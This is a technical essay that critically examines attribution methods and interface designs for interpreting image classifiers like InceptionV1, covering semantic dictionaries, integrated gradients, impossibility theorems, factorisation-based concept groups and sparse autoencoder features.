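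On networks trained on ImageNet, smoothing improved the insertion score by 0.84% but worsened the deletion score by 16.2%. Replacing the layers that skip positions with smoother ones also worsened the deletion score, by 11.8%. Herdt and colleagues suggest that, because the original network skips positions, it really relies on some pixels more than on their neighbours. Neither *Distill* article reports a comparable test of relaxed pooling, which may make maps easier to read partly by hiding real differences in how much the network relies on neighbouring positions.

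### What other rules would change

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the actual activations with an average of gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline h′, usually all zeros, to the actual activations h. For activation j,

contribution(j, c) = (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × average of ∂logit(c)/∂hⱼ at h′ + α(h − h′), for α from 0 to 1

These contributions always add up to the difference between the logit at h and the logit at the baseline. Averaging also makes the result depend less on the gradient at one point. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes activation times gradient as prone to noisy fluctuations because it relies on the gradient at a single point. The drawback is that the path passes through activation vectors that perhaps no photograph would produce, such as one with every channel at 30%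 of its strength.

Conductance avoids this by fading the input image instead of the activations. As the image goes from a blank baseline to full strength, the program multiplies each small change in a channel's activation by the gradient at that point and adds up the products. Every activation vector along the way comes from an image, although a half-faded photograph is still unlike the network's training data.

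Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit and divides it among the units in the previous layer, in proportion to each unit's activation times its weight. It then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer. In its simplest form, on a network like InceptionV1 with ordinary max pooling, the result equals activation times gradient. The commonly used versions divide the shares differently, for example by favouring positive terms, which reduces noise. Achtibat and colleagues' method, which distinguished the child's irises from the wrinkles, builds on this approach.

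The most direct alternative is to set a channel to zero and run the rest of the network again. This measures the effect of silencing the channel instead of estimating it, but covering every channel in mixed4d once takes 528 runs. It also requires choosing a replacement value. For a channel that is active on nearly every photograph, the channel's average may be more useful than zero.

The rows below use small functions to show how much the results of these rules can differ. Each function stands for all the layers between the channels and the logit.

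| Logit | Activations | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients from zero | Drop after removing one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(h, 3) | h = 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| min(a + b, 4) | a = b = 4 | 0 each | 2 each | 0 each |
| max(0, a + b − 4) | a = b = 3 | 3 each | 1 each | 2 each |

In the top row, the logit saturates once the activation reaches 3, so the gradient at 10 is zero. Activation times gradient therefore gives the channel no credit, even though the logit would be zero without the channel.

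The middle row describes two interchangeable channels, such as two detectors for floppy ears. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged because the other compensates, but removing both lowers it by 4. Of the three rules, only integrated gradients assigns them a nonzero contribution.

In the bottom row, the logit rises only when the two activations sum to more than 4. The logit is 2, and removing either channel reduces it to zero. Activation times gradient gives each channel 3, or 6 in total, because it extends the current slope down to zero activation as if there were no threshold.

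The rules can give different results, even when computed correctly, because they measure different things. Activation times gradient concerns a small change in a channel, integrated gradients divides a total among the channels, and removal concerns the channel's absence. Someone who asks why an image got its label usually wants to know what would have happened without the floppy ear. Activation times gradient helps answer that question to the extent that it predicts the result of removal.

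### Path dependence

The two interchangeable channels also illustrate path dependence. Integrated gradients gives each channel 2 because its path raises both together. If a rises from 0 to 4 first, the logit reaches its maximum before b moves, so a gets all 4, and likewise b gets all 4 if it rises first. All three paths start and end at the same activations, and nothing in the network determines which one to use.

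*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that such interactions might mean the whole idea of attribution is flawed, and suggests that interfaces could show how much a score depends on the path. It argues that the problem is small where semantic dictionaries use attribution. Adjacent layers have an essentially linear relationship, which leaves little room for path dependence. For layers further apart, the article cites practical experience that attribution to the output was much more consistent from high-level features than from pixels.

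The argument about linearity is convincing for mixed5b, where it holds exactly. The main example uses mixed4d, several layers earlier, where the defence is based on experience and the article gives no measurements. The defence is plausible, since a contribution at mixed4d depends on far fewer detectors switching on or off than a contribution at the pixels does.

Herdt and colleagues provide some independent support. They made heatmaps from different layers of four networks and scored them by insertion and deletion. In six of the eight comparisons, the best map came from a hidden layer rather than the input. However, this tests whether attribution finds the right places in an image, not the right channels.

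Herdt and colleagues also ran a sanity check, because earlier research had found that some saliency methods produce similar heatmaps for trained and untrained networks. Such heatmaps reflect the architecture more than what the network learned. When Herdt and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, the scores of their maps fell. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the trained weights and still credit the wrong channel.

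### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a stronger objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

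They prove that for model classes as varied as ordinary neural networks, such a method cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds to changes near a given example. This includes whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the feature has any effect there at all. A single activation h shows why. Suppose that h is 10, and that the logit is 0 when h is 0 and 3 when h is 10. Integrated gradients then gives a contribution of 3 in every one of these cases:

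- The logit rises to 3 early on and stays there, so a small increase in h has no effect.
- The logit rises steadily by 0.3 per unit, so a small increase in h raises it.
- The logit climbs to 6.5 and then falls back to 3, so a small increase in h lowers it.

A positive contribution therefore doesn't establish that more of the feature would raise the logit. The result concerns the worst case over all models in the class, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

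The theorem does not apply to activation times gradient, which is linear but not complete. In the saturating example it gives 0 although the logit differs from its baseline by 3. Bilodeau and colleagues note that plain gradients correctly describe the effects of very small changes, and activation times gradient keeps this advantage. It would give 0, 3 and a negative number in the three cases above. Gradient methods fail for large changes, such as removing a channel. The theorem is therefore a reason not to assume that integrated gradients is safer just because its contributions sum to the logit's difference from its baseline.

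*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. This situation is realistic, since InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear channels that differ slightly in the droopiness, length and surroundings they respond to. The proof assumes that several equally good models use the overlapping features differently, so it mainly applies to rankings meant to hold across retrained networks and matters less for an account of one fixed network.

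### Attribution compared with removal

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For hidden channels, that means removing them and measuring the effect. Researchers still use activation times gradient alongside such checks. *Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* (2026) uses it as the reference score for a vision model, then sets the selected features to zero and measures how much of the correct class's lead disappears.

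*FlyHack* (2026) compares attribution scores with measured effects in models of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. It removes connections one at a time to obtain the true effect of each. Both integrated gradients and a linear approximation closely related to activation times gradient ranked the important connections highly. The sizes of the predicted effects were meaningful only when the attribution was designed for the same intervention used to measure them. For example, a score built to predict the effect of setting a connection to zero does not give the right size for the effect of replacing its signal with an average.

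Even with matched scores, both methods missed some important connections. In the tests that used averages from held-out data, integrated gradients ranked 127 connections outside its top 40 that belonged in the top 20, while the linear approximation did this with 72. About half of these missed connections were inhibitory, meaning they suppress other neurons. The simpler linear approximation did better here, but *NeurFlow* (2025) found that integrated gradients correlated better with the importance of hidden neurons than relevance propagation and several gradient-based rules did, so which rule works better may depend on the network and the test.

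There is also fairly encouraging evidence from language models that the gradient predicts the direction of an effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) removed single features found by sparse autoencoders from models including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall far more often than probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations.

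Gradient-based rankings fail most clearly when components can substitute for one another. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studied transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences. In the reversal task, removing components whose gradient-based rank was too low cut accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.1 for components whose rank was too high. The results varied widely between training runs, but removing the underrated components seriously reduced accuracy in all of them.

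In the sorting task, removing the highly ranked components one at a time reduced performance by only 3.1 points each, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8. Testing them only singly would have made them look unimportant, like the two interchangeable channels in the table. None of these tests used InceptionV1, but its overlapping floppy-ear channels could behave the same way. Removing those channels singly and then together would show whether a low score means that floppy ears don't matter to the decision, or only that the network has more than one detector for them.

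## The semantic dictionary: pictures and contributions for one image

A semantic dictionary lists the activations that one photograph produces in a layer and puts a picture of the channel next to each. The original definition, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, sorts the entries from largest activation to smallest. This shows what the layer detected but not whether it affected the label. To show that, an interface has to filter or sort the channels by their contribution to a class. In the invented example of the puppy and the kitten, the snout channel has the largest activation, but the floppy ear channel contributes most to the Labrador class's lead.

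### Building the dictionary

To build a semantic dictionary for one position in a photograph, a program does the following:

1. Run the photograph through the network.
2. Choose a layer and read its activations.
3. Pick a position. At mixed4d this gives 528 activations, one per channel.
4. Fetch the stored picture of each channel.
5. Sort the channels by activation.

The pictures don't depend on the photograph, so they need synthesising only once for each network and are quick to fetch afterwards. For InceptionV1, the synthesis takes a few hours on a graphics processor. OpenAI's *Microscope*, an online collection, offers such pictures for every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models.

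Lucid's demonstration code keeps all the pictures for a layer on one sheet. The sheet for mixed4d has 22 pictures in each row, so the code finds channel 300 by skipping 13 rows and then 14 pictures.

The code then lays an invisible 14 × 14 grid over the photograph. For each square, it keeps the four most active of the 528 channels. When a reader points at a square, pictures of those four channels appear, each above a bar whose height is proportional to the channel's activation. The display opens at the square with the largest single activation in the layer. This code does not compute gradients or refer to classes.

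A reader who explores every square will see only four channels at each of 196 positions, or 784 activations, which is less than 1% of the 103,488 in the layer. The opening view shows the position where one channel responded most strongly, which may make the dictionary look clearer than it is elsewhere in the photograph.

### Choosing a layer

Choosing a layer means trading off good pictures against good contributions. Contributions are exact at mixed5b, but the appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes most of the pictures there as nonsensical collages. Lucid's demonstration code has picture sheets for mixed3a to mixed5a but none for mixed5b. The textures in early layers are easy to recognise but reveal little about the class.

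Mixed4d is a reasonable compromise. The appendix shows channels in this layer for dog snouts, primates, snake heads and restaurant dishes. According to the appendix, some neurons at this depth also react to several unrelated things and should be checked against diverse synthetic pictures and dataset examples. The standard dictionary stores only one picture per channel, so a reader has to make that check elsewhere.

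If the stored picture for a channel is wrong or incomplete, every entry for that channel is misleading, even if the activation is accurate. Geirhos and colleagues therefore include the definition of a semantic dictionary in their list of what researchers have expected from feature visualisation.

### The image as a grid of pictures

An activation grid gives an overview of the whole photograph by showing one picture for each position. The code in *Activation Grids*, a notebook that accompanies the original article, synthesises each picture from the whole activation vector at that position instead of looking up single channels. At mixed4d, this produces 196 small pictures that together resemble a mosaic of the puppy and the kitten.

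Some of the mosaic's smoothness comes from the drawing method. When the code synthesised each picture separately, neighbouring ones could clash, for example, one dog snout might face left and the next right. An improved version builds each picture from a part of its own and a part it shares with pictures for similar activation vectors. Any picture can still take any form, but similar vectors now tend to produce matching pictures. When one snout continues across several squares, a viewer therefore can't tell how much of that continuity was in the activations.

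A plain grid also gives weak and strong responses the same space. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead makes each square's area proportional to the length of its activation vector, so a vector four times as long gets a square twice as wide. A larger square isn't necessarily more important to the label, because a patch of background can excite many channels without affecting either animal's score.

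To show how much each position matters, the article computes its contribution to all 1,000 classes. It compresses these scores into a map laid over the grid, and a reader can point at a square to see the classes that position supports most, along with related positions in other layers. The reader can't see which of the 528 channels at that position were responsible.

### Comparing two classes by channel

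The article's main display compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" at mixed4d. It sums each channel's contribution over all positions, keeps channels that contribute strongly to these classes, and shows their pictures with the evidence for each class.

Pointing at a channel brings up a heatmap of where it was active and a list of the classes it supports most. The score next to the picture is a contribution, but the heatmap shows activations. Equally strong responses on the puppy's head and on a cushion would look the same in the heatmap, even if only the one on the head affected the Labrador logit. If the two responses contributed 5 and −5, the channel's total would be zero, and the filter might remove it.

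Achtibat and colleagues avoid this mismatch by drawing a separate contribution heatmap for each channel. The values in each heatmap add up to that channel's score for the class. In a photograph of a spotted woodpecker called a northern flicker, dotted texture contributed most. A channel they named "red spot" contributed on the bird's head and, to a lesser extent, on a red stripe in its tail.

### From a channel to the channels that fed it

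Clicking on a channel shows the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it, and those in higher layers that it supports most. The calculation is again activation times gradient, with a later channel in place of the class. If H(k) is the total activation of the later channel k, the contribution of an earlier channel j is

contribution(j, k) = Σ over positions of h(x, y, j) × ∂H(k)/∂h(x, y, j)

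This approximation is better justified between neighbouring layers than from a layer all the way to the logit. But between neighbouring layers it explains only why a particular channel was active, and chaining such explanations together to explain the label can mislead.

Suppose a mixed4c channel for drooping curves contributes 1 to the floppy ear channel and 3 to the fur channel, each at a single position. In the invented example, each unit of floppy ear adds 2 to the Labrador's lead over the cat, and each unit of fur reduces it by 0.5. The curve channel therefore adds 2 through the ear and takes away 1.5 through the fur, for a total of 0.5. A reader who clicked on the floppy ear and followed the link down would see the 2 but not the 1.5 taken away through the fur.

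The links are also specific to the photograph. Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they called "animal on branch" in VGG-16, another image classifier, for a picture of a bee-eater. The channel's strongest inputs were channels for horizontal wood, brown knobbly surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. They note that other routes through the network could activate the same channel, so a photograph of a squirrel might give a different list.

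### Reading a display carefully

Suppose the two-class display shows a channel whose picture looks like a drooping, furry flap. The heatmap is bright over the puppy's head, and the scores are 6 for "Labrador retriever" and −2 for "tiger cat". The natural reading is that the network saw the puppy's floppy ear and so chose Labrador. This reading combines claims with very different support:

| Claim | Basis |
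|---|---|
| The channel was active near the puppy's head | Measured activations on a 14 × 14 grid |
| It contributed 6 to the Labrador logit and −2 to the cat's | A calculation that uses a linear approximation |
| The channel detects floppy ears | The reader's name for a synthesised picture |
| It responded to this puppy's ear | The reader's inference from the name and the heatmap |
| Without it, "Labrador retriever" would have lost | A prediction that the display does not test |

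The evidence shows only that a channel whose picture resembles a floppy ear was active around the puppy's head, and that its contribution to Labrador over tiger cat, calculated as activation times gradient, was 8. The location is approximate because each position at mixed4d depends on a large area of the photograph, so the channel could have responded to the cheek or to the edge between the fur and the background.

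Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is less cautious. It says the tool makes possible statements like "the floppy ear detector fired", and compares the technique to an MRI scan. It also says that detecting a floppy ear increases the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". However, Lucid's code calculates contributions using the logit rather than the probability, and a channel that raises the beagle's logit more than the Labrador's could lower the Labrador's probability.

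Achtibat and colleagues say that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" are interpretations, based on their own subjective understanding of example images. *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, a page in an online browser of InceptionV1's neurons, shows the synthesised picture, labelled a "visual hypothesis", beside the ten photographs that activated the neuron most. This is better than the standard dictionary's single picture because the reader can see at once whether the photographs fit the name.

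The original article says that its displays should not lead people to wrong conclusions about the model, which is a demanding standard, and acknowledges that they could do better. For example, a heatmap over the puppy's head beside a picture of a floppy ear can lead a reader to accept the fourth claim in the table, although neither the heatmap nor the picture establishes it.

### Why pictures instead of words

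*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that labeling neurons with words instead of pictures would lose information. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droop, length and surroundings of the ears they detect, but a list of words would show each one as "floppy ear". Words would take less space than pictures and be easier to search.

Some familiar sights have no short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network might also learn to detect things for which people have no concept. The article therefore recommends using examples in the same medium as the network's input, such as audio clips for a network that processes sound.

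There is good evidence that automatic names can be arbitrary. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) examined NetDissect, which names a neuron after the labelled concept that best matches its activations. Unlike a synthesised picture, such a name depends on a list of labels. The test used ten neurons from a scene classifier and two collections of labelled photographs. The two collections gave half of the neurons the same or similar names, such as "autobus" and "bus", but the names for the other half had little in common. One neuron was "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other, and another was "washer" or "bicycle".

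However, readers still have to interpret a picture, usually in words. Two people may choose different words without noticing, whereas anyone can test a written name against labelled photographs. A single picture can also omit as much as a name does. One channel's standard picture suggested the tops of dogs' heads, until more pictures pointed to fur. The evidence for the subtle differences between the floppy-ear detectors is how their pictures look, and the article reports no test of whether the channels really differ in those ways.

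Achtibat and colleagues illustrate a channel with the photographs, or parts of photographs, in which it contributed most to a given class. The same channel can therefore have different examples for different classes, much as a word in an ordinary dictionary can have several senses. The drawback is that the reader must look up the channel and the class together.

### A grammar of interfaces

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats all these displays as combinations of a few parts. The content is what a display shows, such as activations or contributions. The substrate is a layer and how the display divides it, such as into positions or channels. The presentation can be synthesised pictures or ordinary charts. Operations such as filtering change what appears.

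| Display | Content | Division of the layer | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Activations | Single neurons | Stored pictures and bars |
| Activation grid | Activations | Positions | One new picture per position |
| Map over the grid | Contributions to classes | Positions | Heatmap |
| Two-class comparison | Contributions to classes | Channels | Stored pictures and scores |
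| Drill-down | Contributions between layers | Channels | Linked pictures |

*Summit* (2019) describes an earlier system, ActiVis, that shows activations in a table with a column for each neuron and a row for each input. The table has the same content as a semantic dictionary, but without the pictures. *Summit* itself uses feature visualisation to show which features a model has detected and how they are related.

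The grammar also suggests displays that nobody had built. For example, if training photographs were added as a substrate, an interface could show which ones most caused the floppy-ear channels to raise the Labrador score. But the grammar describes only what designers can combine, so a new display can fit it and still use an unreliable attribution method or show a misleading picture.

### Too much to read

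The original article acknowledges two problems with its displays. One is the number of entries. The article estimates that it would take hours to understand the long tail of channels that each affect the output slightly.

Leaving out the many small contributions is safe only if their sum is small. If five channels contribute 2 each and 400 others contribute −0.02 each, the five add 10 to the logit and the others take away 8. A display of only the top five would suggest strong support for the class, though the total is 2. The article gives no figure for how much of the total its displayed channels account for.

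*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* found that longer lists of concepts are harder to use. Its 125 participants saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, or with example images instead, and those given concepts marked which ones were present in a photograph. The median time per photograph rose from 17.4 seconds with 8 concepts to 46.2 with 32, and the share of present concepts that participants recognised fell from 71.7% to 56.8%. The paper recommends using fewer than 32 concepts.

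At the 32-concept group's pace of about 1.4 seconds per concept, looking once at each channel of mixed4d would take 13 minutes. Looking at every channel in InceptionV1's nine main layers would take just over two hours, which fits the authors' estimate. Looking at every individual activation in mixed4d would take more than 41 hours. These times may be too low, because recognising a named object is probably easier than interpreting a neuron's picture.

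The limit of 32 is a rough guide. The participants were mostly not specialists, and the paper notes that developers looking for a fault may accept longer explanations if they are more accurate. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses the limit as a benchmark and reports that most of its explanations need no more than eight concepts. It also cites the earlier study's finding that accuracy was best with eight. But accuracy hardly varied in that study. People correctly predicted 64.8% of model outputs from 8 concepts and 63.6% from 32, so the stronger reason to keep lists short is that people save time and miss fewer concepts.

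The authors' other problem is that summing contributions to shorten the list loses information. The table shows two invented sets of contributions to the Labrador logit with the same totals.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear, at the puppy's head | 4 | 0 |
| Floppy ear, at the kitten's head | 0 | 4 |
| Fur, at the puppy's head | 0 | 4 |
| Fur, at the kitten's head | 4 | 0 |
| Total for the floppy ear channel | 4 | 4 |
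| Total for the fur channel | 4 | 4 |
| Total at the puppy's head | 4 | 4 |
| Total at the kitten's head | 4 | 4 |

In case A, the floppy ear channel supports the Labrador label from the puppy's head. In case B, it supports the label from the kitten's head, which would suggest a fault. A reader who saw only the totals by channel and by position could not tell the cases apart. The activation heatmap would help only if the channel was active at just one of the two heads.

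Listing single activations would avoid the loss but make the list far longer, so the article turns to groups of channels and positions instead.

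## Entries that are not single neurons

Grouping channels shortens a semantic dictionary and can also fix misleading entries. Each channel has one picture, but some channels, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. The mixed4e channel for cats, foxes and cars is one example. Suppose its stored picture looks like a cat's face, and it contributes 3 to "sports car" on a photograph of a red convertible. The number may be right, but the entry suggests that something catlike led to the label. On a photograph of a kitten sitting on a car, the entry would not show whether the kitten or the car had activated the channel.

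### More features than neurons

A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a combination of neurons.

A layer with four channels, A to D, can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair of channels. Cats might activate A and B, cars A and C, and floppy ears B and D. Channel A is in three of the six pairs, so its picture may show any of those three features or a mixture. The next layer can still separate cats from cars, because cats activate B and cars activate C.

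This scheme fails when too many features are present at once. A car and a floppy ear together activate all four channels, but so does a cat together with whatever feature uses C and D, so the activations can't distinguish the two cases. Superposition works best when few features are active at a time, which is plausible for photographs, since each one lacks most of the things a network can recognise. With 528 channels, as in mixed4d, there are 139,128 possible pairs, although a real network could not use them all without constantly mixing up features.

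If the superposition hypothesis is right, directions would make better dictionary entries than single channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* introduces semantic dictionaries in terms of neurons but notes that they work with any set of directions.

### What happens when the axes rotate

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) tested whether single neurons are more meaningful than random directions, since superposition might seem to imply that they are not. It used NetDissect, the method that names neurons after labelled concepts. For each channel, NetDissect marked the places where the channel's activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared them with regions that people had labelled with 1,197 concepts. The score was the area covered by both divided by the area covered by either. A channel counted as a detector if its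 score exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. A layer's interpretability was the number of different concepts its channels detected.

"Network Dissection" counted the distinct concept detectors in a 256-channel layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, here trained to recognise scenes. Randomly rotating the layer's axes replaces its 256 activations with 256 new numbers, each a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors, and smaller rotations reduced the number less.

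The rotation loses no information, because reversing it before the next layer gives the same output. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether later layers could learn from the rotated numbers directly. Retraining those layers raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. A network can therefore be just as accurate when its neurons are much less readable.

Single neurons matched labelled concepts far more often than random mixtures did, which is good evidence for using them as dictionary entries. But the experiment does not show that neurons are the best directions, because it compared them only with random ones. It also does not count directions that match concepts missing from its list. Even channels with good scores could be ambiguous. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, one channel responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Zhou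 and colleagues call these generalisations, but it is not always clear whether a neuron has one broad meaning or two separate ones.

A further experiment fits the idea that features compete for neurons. In a modified AlexNet, tripling the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced many more distinct detectors but changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Increasing the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few more detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not have helped with the task.

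### Groups for one photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* finds its groups by non-negative matrix factorisation. The program first arranges the activation cube as a table A with one row per position and one column per channel, so mixed4d gives 196 rows and 528 columns. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ S × D, with no negative entries in S or D

Each row of D is a direction with 528 entries, and the matching column of S gives that direction's strength at each of the 196 positions. The row and column together form one group. The program chooses S and D to minimise the sum of the squared differences between A and S × D. With six groups, S and D contain 4,344 numbers in total, compared with 103,488 in A, so they usually cannot reproduce A exactly.

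Each group's picture is a synthesised image of its direction, and its column of S gives a heatmap. The group's contribution is the dot product of its activations with the gradient of the logit, as in Lucid's six groups for the dog and cat.

The two invented cases described earlier have identical totals by channel and by position, but groups can separate them. Factoring either case's table of contributions into two groups pairs each channel with the correct head.

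Because no entry can be negative, groups cannot cancel each other out. The article reports that such groups seem more independent and meaningful than those found without this rule, although they represent the activations less efficiently.

The designer must also choose which table to factor. Factoring the activations gives groups that describe what the layer detected, factoring the gradients shows what would change the output, and factoring the contributions shows what produced the present output. For example, a patch of grass that strongly excites many channels without affecting either animal's logit may get its own group when the activations are factored but not when the contributions are. Gradients and contributions can be negative, so they need a modified method.

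The main drawback is that the groups are specific to one photograph. The puppy's ears, snout and yellow fur occur close together, so a single group may combine all three. That group would poorly fit a photograph of a black dog with floppy ears because the fur is different. According to the article, reusing the groups on another image would not be effective. Each photograph therefore needs its own factorisation and pictures, and "group 1" has no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next.

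In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) compare such groups across photographs. They start with Achtibat and colleagues' method, which produces about 8,000 neuron heatmaps for one image on the ResNet-34 network. They keep the heatmaps with the highest total contribution, factor them into ten components, and calculate each component's similarity to every neuron's heatmap. White wing patches in two photographs may then match the same neurons even if one bird faces left and the other right. Clustering the components by these similarities produced at most seven features per class.

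The heatmaps were tested on 300 photographs of five bird species, in which the researchers had outlined the features that an expert guide uses to identify each species. The new method used one-thirtieth as many heatmaps as the original method, and its heatmaps overlapped the outlines only slightly less. This small loss is more impressive because the score counts only the best-matching heatmap for each feature, which gives a larger set more chances to do well. However, agreement with a bird guide does not prove that the heatmaps are faithful to the network, which may identify a waxwing by a feature that isn't in the guide.

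### Concepts for one class

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) use the same kind of factorisation to find concepts shared by many images of a class. They collect images that the network assigned to the class, including those it misclassified, and cut random crops from them. Each row of the table contains the average activation of every channel for one crop. They factor the table into a set of directions, then keep those directions fixed and calculate only their strengths for each new image.

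Each concept's pictures are the crops in which it is strongest and a synthesised image of its direction. For "chain saw", the crops appeared to show the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a concept is unclear, the program can take the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factor their activations in an earlier layer. This may separate things that the later layer had merged.

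To measure importance without noisy gradients, CRAFT multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1 and runs the rest of the network on the result. After many repetitions, it calculates how much of the variation in the output depends on each concept, alone or in combination with others. This measure, the total Sobol index, accounts for large changes and interactions that a single gradient misses.

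The share of variation a concept accounts for has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the concept counts for or against the class. Suppose the logit is 3a + b, where a and b are the random multipliers for two concepts. The first concept then accounts for 90% of the variation. If the logit is −3a + b, the first concept still accounts for 90%, although it now counts against the class. A reader needs the sign to understand why "Labrador retriever" beat "tiger cat".

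Fel and colleagues used CRAFT to examine a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet50 had labelled "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which suggests that the network associated shovels with people clearing snow.

Another experiment tested whether explanations helped people predict a network's answers on new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9% for people who saw none. The gain was smaller for a classifier of leaves. For red foxes and kit foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 49.4% of the time in the last session, compared with 58.8% for people who saw none. None of the other methods clearly helped with the foxes either, so readable concepts are not always enough to show why a network fails.

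### Splitting one neuron into several

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, keep the neuron but give it a separate entry for each meaning. They assume that different earlier channels activate a polysemantic neuron for each meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars might respond to whiskers and fur in one photograph and to wheels and windows in another.

The program takes the 100 images that activate the neuron most. For each one, it calculates how much every channel in the previous layer contributed to the neuron, using activation times gradient as the drill-down display does. It then clusters the 100 lists of contributions. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron", illustrated by crops from its images. The program assigns a new photograph to the cluster whose average list is closest to the photograph's own.

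In ResNet classifiers, this method separated one neuron's responses to hairy dogs from its responses to mazes, and another's responses to lipstick from its responses to boars. A neuron's contribution to the class stays the same, but the display can now label it with the meaning that applies to the photograph.

Clustering by activations alone worked less well because activations depend on everything in the image. For a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, images could end up far apart because some contained boats or aeroplanes. Such details have little effect on contributions to the neuron.

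Dreyer and colleagues evaluated the clusters by using CLIP to check whether pictures were similar within a cluster and different between clusters. They left human evaluation to future work. The user chooses the number of clusters, and if it is two, PURE will split even a neuron with a single meaning. PURE never combines neurons, so a feature spread over many neurons stays spread out.

### One set of features for every image

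A sparse autoencoder tries to solve both problems by learning a single set of directions from many images. It describes each activation vector h as

h = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + b + ε

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is its strength, b is a constant vector and ε is whatever the features fail to reproduce. There are usually far more features than channels, but training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one image. The directions stay the same for every image, so the feature dictionary is as reusable as the original dictionary of neurons.

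The picture of a feature can be a set of photographs that excite it strongly or a synthesised image of its direction. Its contribution follows from the chain rule. Raising zᵢ by a small amount moves h by that amount along dᵢ, which changes the logit at the rate dᵢ · ∇logit. Multiplying by the feature's strength gives

contribution(i, c) = zᵢ × (dᵢ · ∇logit(c))

This is activation times gradient with a feature in place of a channel. The new complication is ε.

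Suppose a layer has three channels with activations (4, 3, 1), and the gradient of the logit is (1, 0.5, −2). One feature with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) is active at strength 5, and the constant b is zero.

| Part of the activation vector | Values | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | (4, 3, 0) | 5.5 |
| Error | (0, 0, 1) | −2 |
| Whole vector | (4, 3, 1) | 3.5 |

The error makes up 4% of the vector's squared length, but it cancels more than a third of the feature's contribution. A good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the features account for the decision. A display should show the error's contribution next to the features' contributions, even though the error has no picture.

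Making the reconstruction more accurate can make the dictionary unreadable. *Prisma* (2025), a software toolkit for studying vision models, includes sparse autoencoders that explain 99% of the variance in CLIP's patch activations. They average 758 to 1,008 active features per patch, depending on the layer. The original activation vector has 768 numbers, so the list of active features is usually longer than the vector it replaces.

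### Contributions of sparse features in CLIP

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) combined learned features with contributions in several versions of CLIP. They trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on ImageNet photographs, allowing only 64 features to be active per image. They measured each feature's contribution to CLIP's similarity score for an image and a piece of text, such as a class name. They illustrated each feature with the photographs that activated it most and added a text label using a method from SemanticLens, a tool for convolutional networks.

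The contributions were checked with deletion and insertion tests that removed and restored features instead of pixels, using 50 images from each of 100 classes. With activation times gradient, the score fell fastest as features were removed and recovered fastest as they were restored. This method beat the logit lens, a common shortcut that compares a feature's direction with the text and ignores how active the feature is on the image.

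The pictures were less convincing than the contributions. In the largest analysis, most of the 17,455 features active often enough to study had low clarity, meaning that the photographs that activated them did not look much alike. Strongly activated features tended to be clearer (a correlation of 0.75), so a dictionary that lists only the largest contributions may look clearer than the full set of features. The features still covered 5,363 labels, compared with fewer than 500 for directions found by principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data. The labels came from another CLIP model, which may make some of the same mistakes.

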